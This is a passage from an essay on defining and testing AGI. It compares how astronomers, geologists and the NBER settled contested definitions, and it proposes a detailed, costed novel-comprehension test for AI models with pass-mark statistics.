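Other ratings could easily be different. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is rated high for testability because its method draws on standardized intelligence tests, but graders may reach different totals, so "partial" seems closer. It is also rated high for comparing AI with a well-educated adult, although they haven't published any such adult's score. If we lower both ratings to "partial", DeepMind's levels do at least as well on every criterion and better on autonomy.

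Aguilera Briones has published rules for assigning the ratings, so it would take little work to test how much the ratings depend on the rater. Two people choosing at random would agree on about eight of the 25 ratings in the first five rows, so raters would need to agree on many more than that for the method to be useful.

Aguilera Briones admits that he has a professional interest in the method's success and that someone who wanted to forecast AGI or prevent harm would weight the criteria differently. The audit is less open to this objection because it mostly records facts that others can check. It shows, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and decide when a model has reached them, though Anthropic says it aims to have independent outside reviews.

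The audit also raises the question of whose approval a "community-vetted" definition needs. Most governments regulate and buy AI using definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries receive about 1.12 per cent of the world's investment in AI, although they produce 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output. Aguilera Briones doesn't think every country should write its own definition, but wants each to be able to challenge a shared one and reject later changes, which a vote among AI researchers wouldn't allow.

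### The astronomers' vote on planets

Astronomers settled the meaning of "planet" by a vote at the International Astronomical Union's meeting in Prague in August 2006. The decision required a simple majority of the members present and voting, who held up yellow ballots (IAU 2006). According to The Space Review, an earlier meeting had ended individual members' right to vote on scientific questions, and national representatives restored it early in the 2006 meeting.

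Under the new definition, a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". According to IAU (2006), the definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. A second resolution, which called Pluto a "dwarf planet", passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. A proposal to call Pluto and similar bodies "plutonian objects" lost by three votes.

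Critics immediately attacked the turnout. Only 424 astronomers took part, according to Space.com's *Pluto Demoted*, although the union had almost 10,000 members. SpaceRef's *CSEPR examines movement to set aside IAU planet definition ruling* describes a petition by planetary scientists for a more open process. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, was one of its sponsors. He believed more planetary experts had signed it than had voted.

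Stern also objected to the wording, pointing out in Scientific American's *Astronomers Relegate Pluto to Dwarf Status* that Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids and that Earth hasn't cleared its own path either. Nine years after astronomers agreed on that wording, *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) proposed replacing the vague phrase with a calculation based on the star's mass, the planet's mass and the planet's orbital period. All eight planets pass this test.

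The dispute over Pluto's status has lasted 20 years. NDTV's *Why Pluto Lost Planet Status As NASA Chief Urges Reconsideration* reports that NASA's administrator wants Pluto to be a planet again and that the agency is preparing papers to reopen the question. In Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast*, the astronomer Mike Brown replies that any scientific definition that includes Pluto must also include the Moon and many other bodies.

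Even so, the definition is still in force, so a vote can produce a workable standard without ending the argument. AI researchers would find it harder to set a standard this way. The union already had authority over names in astronomy, which gave publishers and teachers a reason to follow it, and no organization has similar authority over AI. AI companies could also profit from the result and train their systems to pass the test, problems that didn't arise with Pluto.

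### The geologists' rejection of the Anthropocene

Geologists use a slower procedure. In 2009 they set up a working group to consider whether human activity had begun a new epoch, the Anthropocene. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the 'Anthropocene'* explains that a proposal needed more than 60 per cent of the votes in the working group and then in each of two parent committees. The executive committee of the International Union of Geological Sciences would then have to ratify it. In 2019 the working group voted by 29 to 4 to treat the Anthropocene as a formal unit of geological time, beginning in the mid-twentieth century.

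The first parent committee rejected the proposal in March 2024, with 4 votes in favor, 12 against and 3 abstentions; another 3 members did not vote (IUGS, *The Anthropocene*, 2024). *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?* (Zhong, 2024) reports that neither side denied that people had changed the planet. Several members thought that a starting date around 1950 ignored farming, the colonization of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution. Others objected to an epoch shorter than a human lifetime.

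The committee's chair and one of its vice-chairs, neither of whom voted, then challenged the result. They argued that the discussion had been too short and had excluded relevant information. The vice-chair, Martin Head, told Eos that there had also been several breaches of the statutes. According to Johnson (2024), in *Scientific Leaders*, the chair claimed that 11 of the 16 people who voted for or against had served longer than the 12-year limit. The IUGS upheld the vote.

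The missing votes couldn't have changed the outcome. If everyone who abstained or stayed away had voted yes, the proposal would have had 10 votes out of 22, or 45 per cent. The complaint about term limits is more serious, because if it was correct, only five of the yes and no votes were valid. A committee that wants people to accept its decisions should settle who can vote before anyone knows the result.

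The most useful lesson for AGI is that the people who develop a proposal may support it far more than others do. In the working group, 88 per cent of votes were in favor, compared with 25 per cent of the yes and no votes in the next committee. People who spend years developing a proposal are likely to think it's a good one, so the agreement of Hendrycks and 32 co-authors is weak evidence of how other AI researchers would vote.

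The voting rule can also decide whether a definition passes. The astronomers' resolution on Pluto got 60.2 per cent of the yes and no votes, which would barely have met a 60 per cent requirement. With abstentions counted, its share would have been 57.7 per cent, which would have fallen short.

The geologists also showed that a field can keep using a popular term after refusing to define it formally. The IUGS expects scientists and the public to go on talking about the Anthropocene, and AI researchers could do the same with AGI. But geologists can leave the decision to a later generation, while the parties to a contract that depends on AGI need a definition before the contract expires.

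### The economists who date recessions

In the United States, a committee of academic economists decides when recessions began and ended. It belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The NBER defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

The committee looks at employment, income, industrial production and other figures, and judges without a formula how deep, widespread and long the decline was. An extreme result on one of these three criteria can make up for a weak one on another. The recession of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and affected so much of the economy.

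The committee also waits until it has good evidence. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. In July 2021 it announced that the 2020 recession had ended 15 months earlier, in April 2020.

People complain about both the committee's delay and its discretion. In 2022, early figures showed the economy shrinking for two quarters in a row, which many journalists treat as the definition of a recession. The committee didn't declare one, and when the White House said two bad quarters weren't enough, critics accused it of redefining the word. Employment was growing strongly, and later revisions turned the second quarter's fall into a small rise. If the committee had applied the two-quarter rule immediately, it would have announced a recession based on figures that turned out to be wrong.

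This is the closest of the three comparisons, because AI's abilities, like the parts of an economy, don't all move together. A similar committee could decide in 2029 that AI had become general in 2027, after seeing what the 2027 systems could do at work.

However, the NBER relies on statistics that government agencies collect every month, and nobody publishes comparable figures on how much of a bookkeeper's or a nurse's work AI can do without help. The NBER has also dated more than 30 recessions, so outsiders can study its earlier decisions, whereas AGI would arrive only once. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 would have faced both problems.

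A verdict that comes two years late is also no use as a warning. Central banks act on monthly figures without waiting for the committee, and officials worried about dangerous AI could likewise act on test results.

### A test that strangers could judge

Any of these procedures would need a test to apply. One of the five tasks in Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk was to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text. Two people who trusted each other might agree informally on whether a system had passed, but strangers would need the task specified in much more detail.

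The table gives one possible version, assuming pay of $25 an hour for ordinary readers, $50 for people who write, check and mark the questions, and $100 for judges and engineers.

| Part | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The company names a model version. Testers then draw 20 forthcoming novels by lot, five of them from a list of unusual ones. Each novel has 20 questions, and three checkers must agree on every answer. | $54,000 |
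| Human baseline | Ten adults who regularly read novels answer the questions on each book. They may take notes and look back at the text. | $40,000 |
| Harness | Published software gives the model the text and somewhere to keep notes, but no internet access. The model gets one attempt. | $8,000 |
| Cost limit | The model may use up to $200 of computing per book, which is what each reader earns. | $4,000 |
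| Pass mark | The model must score no more than three points below the typical reader overall, and do worse than all ten readers on no more than four books. Two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is. | $7,000 |
| Judges | Testers draw three literature teachers by lot from a pool of people with no job or shares in AI. They settle disputes over marking. | $12,000 |
| Appeal | Anyone may challenge a question or a mark within 30 days. Three new judges decide within another 30, and may remove questions but not add any. | $12,000 and up to two months |
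| Revision date | The rules stay fixed until the end of 2028. Later changes apply only to later tests. | Mistakes in the rules stay until then |

The total is about $137,000. The readers are expensive because each of the 200 readings takes about eight hours, with six for a 90,000-word novel and perhaps two for the questions.

The test's safeguards have drawbacks besides their expense. Using new novels prevents a model from repeating what critics have written, but testers have to publish the questions and answers so that people can appeal, and then can't reuse them. Requiring three checkers to agree removes unfair questions, but also many of the best ones about characters' motives. Banning internet access makes the comparison with human readers fairer, but it also removes a tool that the model's customers use every day.

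The three-point allowance in the pass mark is there because of luck. Suppose the typical reader (the median of the ten on each book, averaged over all 20) gets 90 per cent. A model of exactly the same ability, answering 400 questions, could easily score three points higher or lower by chance:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

The true margin is somewhat wider, because a model that misunderstands a book will probably get several questions about it wrong. With no allowance, this model would fail about half the time. With the allowance, it would nearly always pass, but a model whose true score was three points lower would also pass about half the time. Testers would need four times as many questions to halve the margin. Using 80 novels instead of 20 would raise the costs that depend on the number of books from $105,000 to $420,000.

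The other half of the pass mark is an attempt to define "reliably". Requiring the model never to do worse than all ten readers would set a standard that most ordinary readers would fail. An eleventh reader of the same ability would have a one in 11 chance of coming last on any given book, and so only a 15 per cent chance of getting through 20 books without coming last ((10/11)²⁰ ≈ 0.15). If readers were allowed to come last on up to four books, about 97 per cent would pass.

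Testing a second model at the same time would cost less than $5,000, since the books, questions and readers would be the same. A definition that needed 100 tests at about $140,000 each would cost about $14 million, and more if some of them involved robots. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but the testers would then depend on money from a company they were judging. A fund that several rival companies and governments paid into would be safer.

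### One verdict or a published profile

Under these rules, a model could come last on four of the five unusual novels and still pass. Marcus would have good reason to object, because he was betting that AI would fail on unusual cases. Testers could add a separate pass mark for those five books, but others might then want one for comic novels or questions about unreliable narrators. Publishing the model's scores next to the readers' scores for every book and every kind of question would avoid adding a new rule each time.

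A published profile is easier to misuse than a single verdict. A model no better than the ten readers would still come first on about two of the 20 books by chance. Its maker could truthfully announce that it had beaten every human reader of a new novel, without mentioning the 18 or so books on which it hadn't. The testers could forbid companies to quote one score without publishing the rest, but they couldn't stop anyone else from doing so.

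A profile of results doesn't give a yes or no, but people who need one can agree on a pass mark before the test. Two gamblers might accept the three-point allowance, while a publisher who wants the model to check manuscripts might require that it never come last.

The testers should therefore publish the profile every time, and give a verdict only if they set the pass mark beforehand. They should also name the verdict after the test and its version, such as "passed the 2027 novel test". People who disagree about what AGI means could all accept that statement, and if the rules changed in 2029, it would still be clear what the model had done.
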